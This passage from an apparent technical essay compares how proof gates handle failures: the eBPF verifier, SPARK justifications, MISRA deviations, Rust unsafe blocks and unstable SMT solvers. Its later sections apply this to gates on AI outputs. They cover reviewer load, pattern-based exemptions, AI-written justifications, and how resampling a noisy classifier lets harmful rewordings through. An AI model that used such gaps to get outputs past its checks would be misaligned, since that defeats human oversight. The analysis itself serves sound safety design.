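Better messages can relieve this without changing what the gate accepts. Zheng and colleagues wrote bpfix, a tool that searches the verifier's log for the point where the proof broke down. They gave 75 faulty programs to language models to repair. One model, Qwen3.6 27B, fixed 22 at the first attempt with the raw log and 38 with bpfix's diagnosis. Kernel developers have since redesigned the verifier's own reports. The *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026) lists a merge on 20 August that adds to these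 reports the relevant source lines and the chain of events that led to the failure.

A false rejection can also cause an outage in production. In an incident that Vishwanathan and colleagues cite, the kernel rejected Cilium's valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. They trace this and other failures to "dead" branches, which can never run. Suppose a register must contain exactly 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier could miss the contradiction, follow the impossible branch and end up with a range that had a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then treated the register as if it could hold any value and continued. It might then find an apparent violation in code that would never run, or reach its limit of a million instructions.

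### Higher limits and stronger proofs

Early versions of eBPF allowed programs of at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier stopped after simulating 32,768, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023). In the patch that removed the old size limit for administrators, eBPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov (2019) described how developers worked around these limits. Some split a program into a chain and used all 32 tail calls the kernel permitted. He also mentions applications that compiled a program with some maximum setting, tried to load it, and lowered the setting after each failure until the kernel accepted it.

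The patches first made the verifier much faster. Starovoitov reported that it could now simulate a million instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine, whereas specially crafted programs had previously taken several seconds to check. Linux 5.2 therefore raised the limit to a million instructions in 2019. Unprivileged users, who have no administrator rights, were still limited to programs of 4,096 instructions.

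In the notation of the first section, the developers raised B and left S alone. This kept the guarantee intact, except that the old limit had also limited running time, and raising it weakened that part of the guarantee. When a program could have no loops and at most 4,096 instructions, a single run executed at most 4,096 of them, leaving aside tail calls and calls to other kernel functions. After the change, a run could execute up to a million. That is still finite, and a processor executes a million simple instructions in around a millisecond, so the practical loss was small.

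The increase did not end the complaints. In the cover letter for his patches, Starovoitov wrote that the verifier still relied on a "brute force algorithm" and that large programs could easily reach the new limit.

Later in 2019, Linux 5.3 began to accept loops if the verifier could establish that they end, which it does by simulating each iteration until the loop exits. LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* reports that simulating some loops can exhaust the verifier's limit, even though a better method would handle them easily. Eduard Zingerman presented unfinished work on such a method at a 2026 developer meeting.

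Other changes made the analysis more precise. The verifier once recognised only addresses computed by adding a constant to a pointer (a stored memory address). It now also accepts a pointer plus a variable with a known range, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. A *state pruning timeline* (2026) lists improvements that help the verifier identify paths it can skip, including a 2025 change that computes in advance which registers still matter at each point. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test for the contradictory ranges that dead branches produce. Their full test added 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average, and the Linux developers have merged its central operation into the kernel.

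None of these changes weakened the definition of a safe program, but each added code, and an error in that code can make the verifier accept an unsafe program. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) gives the example of pruning, where an error may make the verifier skip a path it should have examined. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) counts 22 security-related fixes to the verifier in the kernel's history from 2021 and 2022. Letting eBPF programs call their own functions had added 500 lines to the verifier.

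Formal verification has covered part of this risk. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe Agni, a framework whose proofs cover the verifier's handling of arithmetic and jumps in kernels up to an early version of 7.1. The proofs do not cover the rest of the verifier, and they did not reveal the problem with dead branches because they addressed whether the verifier could overlook a value that might actually occur.

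### Letting a solver do the difficult part

The stack-trace program would be easy for an SMT solver, which can reason about the two numbers together. But such solvers contain more than 500,000 lines of code, and kernel developers do not want to trust that much code or run it in the kernel. In a November patch set titled *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Hao Sun (2025) proposed a way to use a solver without trusting it.

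The verifier works as usual until a check fails. It then retraces the instructions that led there and writes their exact effects as a formula, together with the condition under which the program would break the rule. The kernel sends this formula to an external solver. If the solver finds that the condition can never hold, it returns a proof. A checker in the kernel, about 5,000 lines long, goes through the proof step by step. If the steps are valid, the verifier corrects its range and continues.

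Cai and colleagues show a 33-step proof for the stack-trace program. It first establishes that the second trace starts at position n, then that this start plus the maximum length is always 800. This contradicts the claim that the trace could go beyond 800.

In Sun's tests, the new method accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took at most about three seconds on proofs of that size. The method therefore greatly reduced false rejections without changing the requirements. Sun posted the patches as a request for comments, which lets developers discuss a design before deciding whether to merge it.

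Cai and colleagues then found 13 bugs in the checker itself when they tried to describe it formally. Some of its rules were logically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and used the Lean proof assistant to prove that it accepts a proof only if the dangerous condition is impossible. In their tests, Keel loaded exactly the same program files as Sun's checker, rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. So accepting more programs did not require the 13 bugs. Keel's guarantee still depends on several other components, including the C compiler and the part of the verifier that writes the formula. If that formula leaves out a danger, Keel can accept a valid proof for an unsafe program.

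### A promise never to become stricter

*BPF Design Q&A*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, makes the unusual promise that future kernels will accept every eBPF program that earlier versions accepted. If one version accepts the set of programs A₁ and the next accepts A₂, the promise is that A₁ ⊆ A₂.

The commitment protects people who run eBPF in production, since rejecting a program that used to load can take down a network. But it also means complaints can lead the verifier to accept more programs, never fewer. That is harmless while every program in A₁ is safe. If a bug has let unsafe programs into A₁, the developers cannot both fix the bug and keep the commitment.

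In practice they don't always keep it. Alden writes that new kernels "can and do break existing BPF programs", and that developers try to repair unintentional breakage. At a 2025 developer meeting, Daniel Xu reported at least 73 bug fixes between Linux 6.3 and 6.13 that touched only the verifier's main file. He didn't say how many made the verifier stricter. He wanted to turn the verifier into a separate module so that users could get its fixes without a new kernel, but many eBPF developers doubted that this would help.

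The promise also has a large exception for kfuncs, internal kernel functions that developers have opened to eBPF. Programs often depend on these functions, which can change or disappear, and the verifier will then reject programs that use them.

### Helper functions and trusted users

An eBPF program can do little without calling other kernel code. To look up a table entry or find out which process is running, for example, it calls a helper, an ordinary kernel function that developers have made available to eBPF. The verifier checks the arguments the program passes to the helper but not the helper's own code.

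Jia, Sahu and colleagues call helpers "escape hatches". When developers wanted eBPF to do something that was hard to express or verify, they often added a helper for it. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and the number was growing by roughly 50 every two years. About a third could call on at least 500 other kernel functions.

The researchers wrote programs to show how this weakens the guarantee. One passed the verifier and then crashed the kernel through a bug in a helper. The verifier is also supposed to ensure that programs finish, but another program ran for 800 seconds using a helper that runs loops on a program's behalf. The researchers calculated that a more deeply nested version could run for millions of years. They found 18 security-related fixes in helpers over the same two years in which they found 22 in the verifier.

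The verifier doesn't examine helpers, so they are an exempt class of code within each program it accepts. As this class grows, more of a program's work can happen in unverified code, but the proved share of loaded programs stays at 100% because every one has passed the verifier. Measuring the change would require counting the unverified functions that each program can reach, as Jia, Sahu and colleagues did for the helpers.

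Pressure from users does not explain all of this growth. The kernel's documentation says that eBPF's design requires major new functions to come as helpers and similar kernel objects, so the design included some code that the verifier doesn't check. Nor does a helper necessarily make the kernel more dangerous, since the alternative might have been a conventional kernel module, which the verifier doesn't check at all. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues write that the helper interface has only around 200 functions, most of them self-contained, which makes it much easier to reason about than the interface for modules. The earlier paper's criticism still applies to the verifier's guarantee, which depends on more helper code working correctly every year.

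The kernel community also limited whose programs the verifier has to check. Programs from unprivileged users were the hardest to admit safely, because those users may be hostile and can search deliberately for gaps. Jia, Sahu and colleagues report that by 2023 the community was turning down proposals to let such users load programs. *Rex* states that eBPF and similar systems no longer pursue unprivileged use in practice, and that safety in these systems means preventing programming errors. Some developers have since tried to make unprivileged use possible again. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) mentions work on barriers against a class of processor attacks, and these barriers might allow more unprivileged programs.

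This retreat left the verifier's rules in place but reduced what they had to protect against. An attacker would look for obscure gaps in the verifier that a careless administrator is unlikely to hit. Protection against attackers now depends more on restricting who may load programs, and that control is crude. Patel, Ghosn and Kogias (2026) point out that Linux grants the right to load eBPF through broad privileges such as CAP_BPF. A compromised process with these privileges can spy on other activity using a program that the verifier has accepted as safe.

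Anthropic's verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity also check who the user is, but they give vetted users a looser filter. On Linux, every program an administrator loads must still pass the verifier, though the size limit is much higher than it was for unprivileged users.

### Whether to keep the verifier at all

Once only trusted users can load programs, some of them question the need for a gate. Several LWN readers did so in comments on Alden's article about the verifier's stability. One noted that an administrator can already load a kernel module written in C without any proof. He suggested that people run the verifier themselves outside the kernel, then tell the kernel to load the program. For properties such as termination, he thought an administrator should be able to say "trust me".

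His proposal would make the gate advisory, with a waiver for anyone who has administrator rights. Other readers objected. One said he uses eBPF because he can be fairly sure that loading a program won't break his system. Another doubted that people would have the discipline to run an optional check. These are only comments on a website, and the kernel still verifies administrators' programs.

Researchers have proposed ways to keep a gate while proving less about a program before it runs. Huang's ePass, for example, changes programs before they reach the verifier. According to the eBPF Foundation, ePass inserts checks that operate while the program runs, so that the verifier can accept valid programs it would otherwise reject. For the stack-trace program, such a check could test whether the second trace fits before the program writes it. The verifier still has to accept the altered program,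 so its guarantee applies to what the kernel runs. The extra checks add to the program's running time.

Jia and colleagues go further in *Rex* and remove the separate verifier. Developers write programs in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and may not use unsafe blocks, which permit operations the compiler cannot check. Programs call the kernel's helpers through a library of Rust functions. Rex checks the remaining requirements at run time. It monitors stack use and uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. If a program fails partway through, Rex releases the resources it held.

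The change is largest for termination. Rex runs a program without first requiring proof that it will finish, and stops it only if it exceeds its time limit. This eliminates false rejections over termination, but a faulty program now fails while handling real work instead of when it is loaded. The kernel survives in both cases, but a failure at runtime might bring down a network service that depends on the program.

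For the other requirements, Rex replaces the verifier with the Rust compiler. The compiler also rejects some safe programs, but developers learn its rules as part of the language and get errors that refer to their own source code. The researchers rewrote BMC in Rex and found the result cleaner, and in their benchmarks Rex programs ran as fast as eBPF programs. They have not measured how often Rust's rules would obstruct developers who now struggle with the verifier.

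Jia, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that Rex makes the kernel depend on the Rust compiler and its tools, and adds complexity at run time. Cai and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because it greatly increases the amount of code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Jia, Qin and colleagues do not expect Rex to replace eBPF everywhere. They recommend it for large, complex programs and would leave small ones, such as packet filters, to the existing verifier, which is less likely to wrongly reject small programs than large ones.

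## Signed exceptions in SPARK and unsafe code in Rust

A developer whose safe program fails the eBPF verifier cannot ask for an exception, and has to change the program or wait for a better verifier. SPARK and Rust let engineers keep code that the tools could not prove if they mark it in the source. Engineers have used SPARK since the late 1980s and stable Rust since 2015, so there is a long record of how people use these exceptions in both.

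### Justifying a check in SPARK

GNATprove, the proof tool for SPARK, looks for every place in a program where something could go wrong, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. It then tries to prove that each of these checks always succeeds. When it fails to prove one, an engineer can add an annotation directly after the line:

```ada
Average := Total / Count;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive, "divide by zero",
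                 "Count is at least 1 once a reading has arrived");
```

The annotation contains a category, the text of the message to silence and a reason. "False_Positive" means the check cannot fail, even though the tool could not prove it. "Intentional" means the check can fail, but the engineer does not consider this a bug. According to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, the category is documentation and has no effect on the tool. GNATprove doesn't evaluate the reason either. The manual's sample reason, "reviewed by John Smith", names a reviewer whom a later reader could ask but doesn't explain why the message can be silenced.

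GNATprove moves the check to the "Justified" column of its summary table. In AdaCore's example table, the tool proved 2,006 of 2,025 checks and a person justified the other 19. Both categories go into the same column, so those 19 could include known failures that someone decided to tolerate, and a reader would need the source code to find out how many.

AdaCore warns that a mistaken justification can also hide later failures, including in checks that nobody waived. After each check, GNATprove considers only the executions in which that check succeeded. If Count can in fact be zero and the next line divides 60 by Count, GNATprove still reports the second division as proved, because it assumes the first succeeded.

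Engineers can also use "pragma Assume", which leaves less of a trace in the table. If an engineer uses it to state that Count is greater than zero, and gives a reason, the prover can use that premise from then on. GNATprove then counts both divisions as proved, because the "Justified" column covers only direct annotations. In the first section's terms, the annotation is a waiver and lowers the proved share, while the assumption weakens the specification and leaves the proved share at 100%. AdaCore recommends the annotation for simple run-time checks and asks engineers to inspect assumptions carefully.

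Engineers can also exempt a whole procedure or package. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* describes a "Skip_Proof" marking that stops GNATprove from issuing messages about run-time errors or functional contracts (statements of what the code should do) inside the marked code. Engineers who justify a check have seen the message about it, but "Skip_Proof" also covers checks that GNATprove never attempted.

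### How many checks engineers justify

The best published figures come from iFACTS, which British air traffic controllers have used since 2011 to predict the paths of aircraft and detect conflicts between them. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) calls it perhaps the best example of a SPARK project that aimed to rule out run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array.

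On a mailing list for safety engineers in 2015, Roderick Chapman gave figures for one operational build, which had about 250,000 lines of code and produced 152,927 formulas to prove. The tools proved 98.76% of them without help. For the rest, the engineers either supplied extra lemmas (intermediate facts that help the prover) or reviewed the formula by hand. Bishop (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, calculated that the rest came to 1,896 formulas. He asked how long the reviews had taken, because similar ones he had done with other tools had taken days of work.

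Chapman did not say how many of the 1,896 the engineers settled by review alone, so the share they accepted without a proof was at most 1.24% and may have been much lower. The specification was also fairly modest. A proof that iFACTS never divides by zero does not show that it predicts an aircraft's path correctly.

Stronger specifications take more work to prove. Chapman, Dross and colleagues describe "ghost code", which engineers write only to guide the prover and which the compiler discards. For a library of red-black trees, a way of keeping data sorted, the ghost code was five times as long as the program. A justification takes one line, so engineers under deadline have a reason to prefer it, and the difference in effort grows as specifications get stronger. SPARK projects often respond by proving less. On SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters operate safely from ships, the engineers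 proved full functional correctness only for the most critical part and the absence of run-time errors for the rest.

### MISRA's deviation procedure

GNATprove accepts a justification from anyone who can edit the source. MISRA, a consortium that publishes rules for writing C and C++ in cars and other critical systems, asks for much more before engineers break one of its rules. For some of these rules, no tool can always decide whether a program complies. MISRA's procedure for exceptions would work equally well for a proof gate.

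MISRA (2020) forbids any violation of its "mandatory" rules. To violate a "required" rule, engineers need a deviation, which is a violation that someone has formally approved. They may violate "advisory" rules without one but still have to identify the violations. A deviation record contains:

- the rule that the code violates;
- the circumstances in which the violation is acceptable;
- the reason for it;
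- the background, including the relevant language issues;
- any risk assessment and precautions that the engineers must observe.

The record must also let a reviewer find every affected place in the code. A designated technical authority must approve the exception, and may not do so merely for the developer's convenience or when a reasonable alternative would comply. Acceptable reasons include accessing hardware and improving some other quality of the code, such as speed, provided the code remains safe and secure.

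MISRA's invented example shows how much work this can be. In a vehicle's software, a multiplication takes one processor cycle if it breaks the rule but up to 100 if it complies, because of a compiler quirk. The slow version could make the vehicle miss its legal emissions target. The engineers considered a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine, and recorded why each was unsuitable. A software team leader raised the request on 14 March, and an engineering director approved it on 12 April. The deviation covers ten tagged places in the code.

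Most deviations fall into familiar patterns, so MISRA also provides for permits. A permit describes a common case and the conditions under which a violation is acceptable. For example, the permit for the multiplication limits it to two 16-bit numbers and a 32-bit result. Permits save paperwork, but someone still has to check that each case fits. MISRA published a first collection for its 2012 C rules in March 2021. That month, David (2021) stressed in *MISRA 2012 C Permits*, on a mailing list about safety in the Xen software project, that engineers should use permits as a basis for their own deviations, not as ready-made deviations.

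At the start of a project, the customer and supplier agree which rules to make stricter, and the customer can restrict deviations to cases covered by approved permits. The two may switch off advisory rules but cannot downgrade required ones, so a supplier who finds a required rule inconvenient halfway through has to ask for individual deviations. The Linux developers' promise about eBPF has the opposite effect, since it commits them to keep accepting whatever they have accepted before.

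At the end, the supplier hands over the deviation records and a summary that gives each rule one compliance level. A required rule is marked either "compliant" or "deviations", and one deviation gets the same mark as a thousand. A customer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the number of exceptions has grown.

The supplier may apply a less strict plan to code from outside the project, because rewriting working code can introduce new faults, but must still review that code's violations. The C standard library is exempt unless a rule specifically includes it, much as the eBPF verifier does not examine the kernel's helper functions.

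### Unsafe blocks in Rust

Rust does not require programmers to give a written reason for a waiver. Its compiler includes a borrow checker, which controls references to data that another part of the program owns. At any moment, a piece of data may have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it. This rule prevents a program from using memory that it has already freed or moved, among other errors.

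It also rules out some memory-safe programs. Chapman and colleagues describe this effect in SPARK, which adopted a similar ownership policy for pointers in 2019. SPARK programs can use pointers to build simple lists and trees, but not a doubly linked list, in which every item points to both its neighbours. Rust's standard library does contain one, implemented with unsafe code.

Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer may do a few things that the Rust compiler otherwise forbids, such as following a raw pointer (a bare memory address) or calling a function marked unsafe. The borrow checker still checks ordinary references inside the block, so the programmer takes responsibility only for the extra operations.

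The following function takes a list of bytes and returns the one at position i:

```rust
fn read(items: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *items.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The call to `get_unchecked` skips the usual test that position `i` exists. A caller can then write `read(&items, 1000)` for a list of ten bytes, and the compiler will accept it, although the program would read memory outside the list. The caller has written only safe code, so the fault is in the function. Its author should have tested `i` or marked the whole function `unsafe` to warn callers.

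Safe code can also break an unsafe block that used to be correct. If the block relies on a stored buffer length, a nearby line of safe code that sets the length too high makes the block read past the end of the buffer. A reviewer therefore has to examine all the code that can change what the block relies on. Rust programmers usually limit the amount of such code by making the data private to one module.

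### How many Rust packages use unsafe code

Several groups have counted unsafe code in crates, Rust's packages. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the "unsafe" keyword in fewer than 30% of libraries, but more than half depended on unsafe code once calls into other libraries were counted. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) compiled more than 31,000 crates and found unsafe features in 23.6% of them.

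In May 2024 the Rust Foundation published a newer count in *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. Of roughly 127,000 crates with a significant amount of code, 19.11% used the `unsafe` keyword and 34.35% directly called another crate that did. Most uses were calls to code in other languages, such as C, which the Rust compiler cannot check.

The Rust Foundation counted only direct calls, while Evans and colleagues followed the whole chain, so the 34.35% does not show a decline from "more than half". Both figures understate the reach of unsafe code, since nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, which contains plenty of it. Counts of crates with their own unsafe code are easier to compare, and they suggest that the share has stayed below a third while the number of crates has grown enormously. However, these counts give a tiny library the same weight as a large one.

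Rare exceptions can still be wrong. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2021) built Rudra, a tool that looks for common mistakes in unsafe code, and ran it on all 43,000 or so packages in Rust's public registry. In 6.5 hours it led them to 264 previously unreported memory-safety bugs. Programmers had marked the unsafe code in those packages as Rust requires. This didn't make the code correct, but the researchers could use the marking to decide where to look.

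### When a better checker removes the need

Some exceptions and workarounds become unnecessary when the checker improves. This function greets a user by name if it finds the user's number in a table, and otherwise adds the user as a guest:

```rust
fn greet(names: &mut HashMap<u32, String>, id: u32) {
    let found = names.get(&id);
    if let Some(name) = found {
        println!("Hello, {name}");
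        return;
    }
    names.insert(id, String::from("guest"));
}
```

The variable "found" may hold a reference into the table. Rust's original checker treated that reference as in use until the closing brace, so it rejected the insertion, which changes the table. The program is safe because nothing uses "found" after the greeting. In December 2018, Rust's developers released a new analysis called non-lexical lifetimes, which accepts the function because it ends a borrow after the last point where the program may use the reference.

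Suppose the function instead returns a reference to the name in both cases, rather than printing it. If it finds the name, the caller will use the reference after the function ends, so non-lexical lifetimes treats the table as borrowed for the rest of the function on every path. It therefore rejects the insertion, which is another false rejection because no reference exists on the path where the search found nothing. Polonius, a later design for the checker, tracks which borrows a live reference could have come from at each point in the program. There are none at the insertion, so it accepts the program. Polonius started as an experimental option, and until programmers could use it, they typically searched the table twice to satisfy the compiler.

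Neither improvement relaxed the rule about readers and writers. Non-lexical lifetimes also caught some faulty programs that the original checker had accepted by mistake. Rust's developers first issued warnings for these programs, then began turning the warnings into errors in late 2019, so the checker began accepting more safe programs and rejecting more faulty ones at about the same time.

Waivers can remain in the code after improvements to a tool have made them unnecessary. Yannick Moy of AdaCore explains that GNATprove warns about a justification that no longer matches any message, so that engineers can delete it. A team can treat these warnings as errors. The Rust compiler similarly warns about an unsafe block that contains no unsafe operations, but it doesn't warn when safe code could achieve the same result.

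### What keeps exceptions few

Signatures cannot be the main reason exceptions are rare. Rust requires none, and about four in five crates still have no unsafe code of their own. The checker accepts most of what programmers want to write, and where it doesn't, they can often call a library that already contains the unsafe part, written and tested. On iFACTS, too, the prover proved nearly all the formulas, leaving 1,896 for the engineers. If it had proved only 80%, they would have faced more than 30,000 and would probably have read each one less carefully. A precise checker and readily available compliant alternatives seem to matter more than the approval procedure, though nobody has compared them in a controlled way.

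Whether the remaining exceptions are legitimate depends more on procedure. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of a published process for vehicle software written in SPARK, requires a peer review of every justification. The reviewer must find a convincing explanation of why the message does not indicate a bug and why the engineer had no straightforward way to avoid the waiver. A justification consisting only of "Reviewed by John Smith" would fail both requirements. Each justification needs a unique identifier and should cover one specific message.

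This narrowness partly guards against accidents, because a misplaced annotation can cover a whole procedure. NVIDIA also tells reviewers to search the source for every "pragma Assume", which the summary table would not reveal, and to review all code where SPARK or its proofs are switched off. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* lists the review of justifications among the assumptions that engineers need to address when they use SPARK. A table with no unproved checks gives little assurance if nobody has reviewed the justifications.

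The search works because every waiver is a fixed phrase in a text file. A Rust team can likewise search for "unsafe", or forbid it throughout a crate with a single line. Many Rust projects ask for a comment above each unsafe block explaining why the code is safe, but the compiler accepts the block without one.

Requiring effort from the signer helps as long as evading the rule would take more. MISRA's record, which requires a list of rejected alternatives and a director's signature, discourages casual requests. If engineers had to complete one for each of a thousand similar cases, they would look for a way to exempt the whole file. Permits reduce this temptation by making routine cases quicker to handle, which also leaves reviewers more time for new ones.

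### Thousands of outputs an hour

These arrangements depend on the exceptions being few and lasting. An engineer justifies a division once, and the justification applies every time the program runs, perhaps for years. A gate on an AI system's outputs has to check a new case with every request, so a waiver for one answer does not apply to the next.

Suppose such a system produces 3,000 outputs an hour, each with a single check, and the prover fails on 1.24% of them, the share on iFACTS. About 37 outputs an hour would need a decision. At ten minutes each, six people would have to work without a break. If each output has 20 checks that fail independently at that rate, the share of outputs with at least one unproved check is

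1 − 0.9876²⁰ ≈ 0.22.

That is about 660 outputs an hour, enough to occupy 110 reviewers, and an operator is unlikely to employ that many. Shorter reviews would require fewer reviewers, but a reviewer cannot establish in 30 seconds that a prover's failure is harmless.

The operator could instead approve exceptions by pattern, as MISRA does with permits and as Anthropic does when it gives verified professionals a looser filter. This can work for machine-generated code. MathWorks' *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C:2012 Compliance* covers Embedded Coder, which generates C code. It requests one deviation to cover all generated logical expressions with a standard mathematical function on the right-hand side. The MISRA rule forbids side effects there, and these functions may set a global error variable. Embedded Coder never uses that variable, so the same argument applies to every instance, including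 future ones.

An operator has no comparable assurance about a language model's next output. Even if the operator has reviewed 50 blocked answers of some type and found them all harmless, the 51st may not be. An operator who approves a pattern on that basis has created an exempt class, whatever they call it. Approval would be safer if the gate could check the permit's conditions mechanically, as a tool can check that two numbers have 16 bits, but those conditions would then be part of the specification.

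An engineer who justifies a check can read the code, test it and ask the person who wrote it, whereas someone who wants an answer released may understand neither the formula nor why the prover stopped. If an AI system writes both the code and the justification, giving a written reason no longer takes the signer any effort. GNATprove would still accept the annotation, so any protection would have to come from a reviewer who did not write it.

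## Time limits and unstable solvers in automated verification

A proof gate's rejections are noisy too, because of the way SMT solvers search. The prover sometimes fails on an output and then succeeds on the same output when run again, so an operator can rerun it before sending an unproved output to a reviewer. This noise can make a gate block an output that complies, but it cannot make a sound solver prove a false claim.

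### How a solver searches

To check a claim, the gate asks the solver for a case that breaks it. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, a workshop paper from 2025, illustrate the search with a small formula. It requires x < 0, y < 0 and at least one of x + y > 0 and x · y < 0. One part of the solver treats these comparisons as bare statements that can be true or false. Another part knows arithmetic and checks whether the chosen values can hold together. The search goes as follows:

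1. The formula demands x < 0 and y < 0, so the solver sets both to true. The arithmetic part finds no conflict.
2. The remaining condition offers a choice, and the solver guesses that x + y > 0.
3. Two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum, so the arithmetic part reports a conflict. The solver goes back and sets x + y > 0 to false.
4. Now x · y < 0 has to be true, but the product of two negative numbers is positive. The solver has no choices left and answers "unsat".

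The solver could equally have guessed x · y < 0 first. With two alternatives the order hardly matters, but a real query may contain thousands, and a poor order can keep the solver running past any reasonable time limit. Solvers choose the order using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work.

Statements about "every" item make the search harder. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through a list of numbers and maintains an upper bound. The solver must show that, after each step, the bound is at least as large as every number so far. It assumes that some number j is larger than the bound, then applies the general rule about earlier numbers to j and reaches a contradiction. But the rule has infinitely many instances, and the solver has to find the one about j. The query is produced by Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and is about 6,000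 lines long because Verus adds general facts about lists and other constructs. The solver can spend its whole time limit drawing true but useless conclusions from those facts.

### Proofs that depend on names and order

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and altered each one without changing its meaning. They shuffled its assertions, which is roughly what happens when a programmer moves a function within a file. They also renamed its symbols and changed the random seed the solver uses for some of its choices. For each type of alteration, they made 60 variants and gave Z3, the solver behind most of these projects, 60 seconds per variant. They counted a query as unstable if Z3 proved some variants but not consistently, with cut-offs at 5% and 95% success.

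With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The projects differed widely:

| Project | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security hypervisor, in Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Parts of Komodo rewritten in a restricted logic | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV, a data store, in Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV with a different treatment of memory | 5,600 | 3.1% |
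| DICE⋆, a protocol for starting a computer securely | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm, a compiler that isolates untrusted code | 1,755 | 0.2% |

vWasm's developers told the researchers that they had done a lot of manual work to keep their proofs stable. The restricted version of Komodo has the same kind of advantage as Amazon's Cedar language, because its developers could only write claims that a solver can always decide in principle.

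Upgrading the solver can also break proofs. Between two versions of Z3 released in 2019 and 2020, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small code changes that affected the order in which Z3 lists alternatives, but not what was true or provable.

These figures probably understate the problem for a gate on AI outputs. The six projects were finished, so their developers had already fixed the worst cases, whereas a gate would check most outputs for the first time. Harder queries also tend to be less stable. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested queries from model checking, which tries to prove that a program can never reach an error state. By its somewhat different definition of instability, Z3 was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen queries and on 29% of those selected because at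 least one solver had timed out.

Newer verification tools produce fewer unstable queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that *Mariposa*'s test found none among 363 queries from one Verus project and five among 1,472 from another.

With a fixed random seed and a step limit, such as GNATprove's, the same output always gets the same verdict from the same solver version. But this only hides the noise, since a different compliant output may still fail because of its variable names.

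### Repairing unstable proofs

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attributed 78% of the instability in existing collections of queries to irrelevant context (facts that a proof doesn't need), and built a tool that filters it out before the solver starts. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposed rewriting every query into a standard form so that names and order wouldn't affect the solver. This reduced instability by 20% on one project, but raised it by 76% on another and by 4% overall.

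*Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the source of those results, presents a more targeted method. Its tool compares a variant of a query that the solver proved with one that it failed to prove, and looks for general facts that the solver applied far too often or too rarely in the failed attempt. It then deletes such a fact, or replaces it with the few instances that the successful proof used, and tests whether the query has become stable. This stabilized 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), most of them with a single edit.

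The repair cannot make a false claim provable. When it removes a premise, anything the solver proves from the remaining premises also follows from the full set. Adding instances of a rule that is already present only supplies facts the solver could have derived from that rule.

These results also explain why a longer time limit helps less than expected. In 129 of the 615 cases, the solver stopped quickly, often in under a second, because it had missed a fact it needed, so more time would not have helped. In the other 486, it worked through irrelevant facts until it timed out. In the *Mariposa* study, raising the limit to as much as 150 seconds let Z3 solve more queries, but the share of unstable queries barely changed.

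Cebeci and colleagues suspect that ordinary engineering faults cause most instability. They spent several days on each of 11 unstable queries and found a fixable cause every time. Six came from bugs in Z3, two from unsuitable settings, and three from users' mistaken expectations about how the solver treats certain hints. Three of the queries had timed out in every variant and took less than a second once the bugs were fixed. The researchers did not choose the 11 queries systematically, so the sample cannot show how common such causes are.

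### Why a second attempt is safe

Suppose that each attempt, on a fresh variant of the same query, succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. After k attempts the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a solver has a 30% chance of proving a compliant output on each attempt, it has about a 97% chance of proving it at least once in ten attempts. If the output violates the specification, a sound solver will never prove it, however many times it tries. Retrying therefore reduces false rejections without adding false acceptances.

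A classifier has no such protection. If each rewording of a harmful request has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40%. An operator who resampled a noisy classifier until it approved would be helping the attacker.

The argument depends heavily on the solver being sound, because retrying also gives a faulty solver more chances to be wrong. Shah and colleagues point out that verification tools trust solvers in which researchers have found bugs. Suppose a bug makes the solver wrongly answer "unsat" on one in 1,000 variants of a false claim. Over 256 attempts, there would be a 23% chance of at least one wrong answer. (Zhou, Shah and colleagues used up to 256 variants, and four versions of Z3, to obtain the proofs that their tool analyses.) A gate that runs several solvers and accepts the first proof has the same weakness, since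 one unsound solver can let a violation through.

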